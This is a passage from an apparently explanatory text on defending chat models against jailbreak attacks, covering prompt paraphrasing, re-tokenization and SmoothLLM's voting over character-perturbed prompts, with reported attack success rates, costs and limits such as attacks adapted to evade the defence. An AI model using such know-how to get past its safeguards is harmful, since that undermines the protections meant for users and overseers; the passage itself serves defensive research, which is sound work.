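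### Paraphrasing and re-splitting

Jain and colleagues also tested two ways of cleaning a prompt. The first has another language model paraphrase it, which should preserve the meaning but discard the exact wording that a computed attack relies on. The second splits the text into smaller tokens than usual. "Studying" might become "study" and "ing", which gives the model a different sequence of vectors but leaves the text the same for a reader.

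Paraphrasing was the more effective of the two, but it made answers to ordinary requests worse and needs a second model for every prompt. It can also damage a request whose exact wording matters, such as a question about a line of code. Re-splitting needs no second model, but it gives the model token sequences that were rare in its training. Neither method does much about a harmful request in fluent language, because a good paraphrase will preserve the request. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) describe the results of Jain and colleagues as mixed, and strongest for methods that detect suspicious prompts instead of cleaning them.

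### Voting over altered prompts

SmoothLLM applies the voting idea to prompts.

1. Make several copies of the prompt and randomly change a small share of the characters in each, for example 10%.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Use an automatic judge to decide which of the answers are harmful.
4. Return one of the answers that agrees with the majority.

This works because computed attack strings often stop working after a few typing errors, while an ordinary request remains understandable. As with purified copies of an image, the vote helps if the attack fails on most copies and can do harm if it still works on most of them.

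Without a defence, the main attack in the tests succeeded on 98% of prompts for Vicuna and 51% for Llama 2, two open chat models. SmoothLLM reduced these rates to 13.9% and 3.1% with only two copies of the prompt, and to below 1% with more than six. It was less effective against an attack that uses ordinary language, only halving that attack's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

Robey and colleagues derive a formula for the probability that SmoothLLM works, but it assumes that the attack fails whenever at least $k$ characters of the attacker's string change. Whether this holds depends on the attack, and an attacker can look for a string that tolerates more changes, so the formula is not a certificate like the one for images. The researchers also tried an attack adapted to SmoothLLM, which worked no better than the original. As with image defences, this may only mean that the adapted attack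 was weak.

The model has to answer every copy, so ten copies take about ten times the computation. The altered characters also make ordinary answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. A variant avoids much of this loss by using the copies only for the vote, then answering the original prompt if the copies seem harmless. It followed instructions as accurately as the undefended model and was about as robust as the standard version.

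Text defences of all three kinds have generally lost much of their apparent protection when researchers tested them with stronger attacks designed for them.

### What carried over from images

Adversarial training carried over to malware, tables and text better than the other two defences. Its min-max objective works for any kind of data, but researchers had to replace the norm budget with a list of permitted edits for programs and with weighted columns for tables. For text, they kept the norm budget but applied it to the word vectors, so the model trains on inputs that nobody can send as text.

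Defences for malware, tables and text can still remove perturbations by discarding details that an attacker relies on, but they cannot assume that neighbouring values resemble each other. Malware defences instead delete filler and round features, which stops only simple attacks. Paraphrasing is the closest counterpart to purification with a generative model, and it also struggles with attacks that already look natural.

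Only the voting step of smoothness enforcement carried over. Chunks of a file or random changes to characters replaced Gaussian noise and ℓ2 distances. Of these methods, only chunk voting kept a sound guarantee (apart from the occasional missing vote), because it counts how many votes an attacker can change without assuming how the attack behaves.
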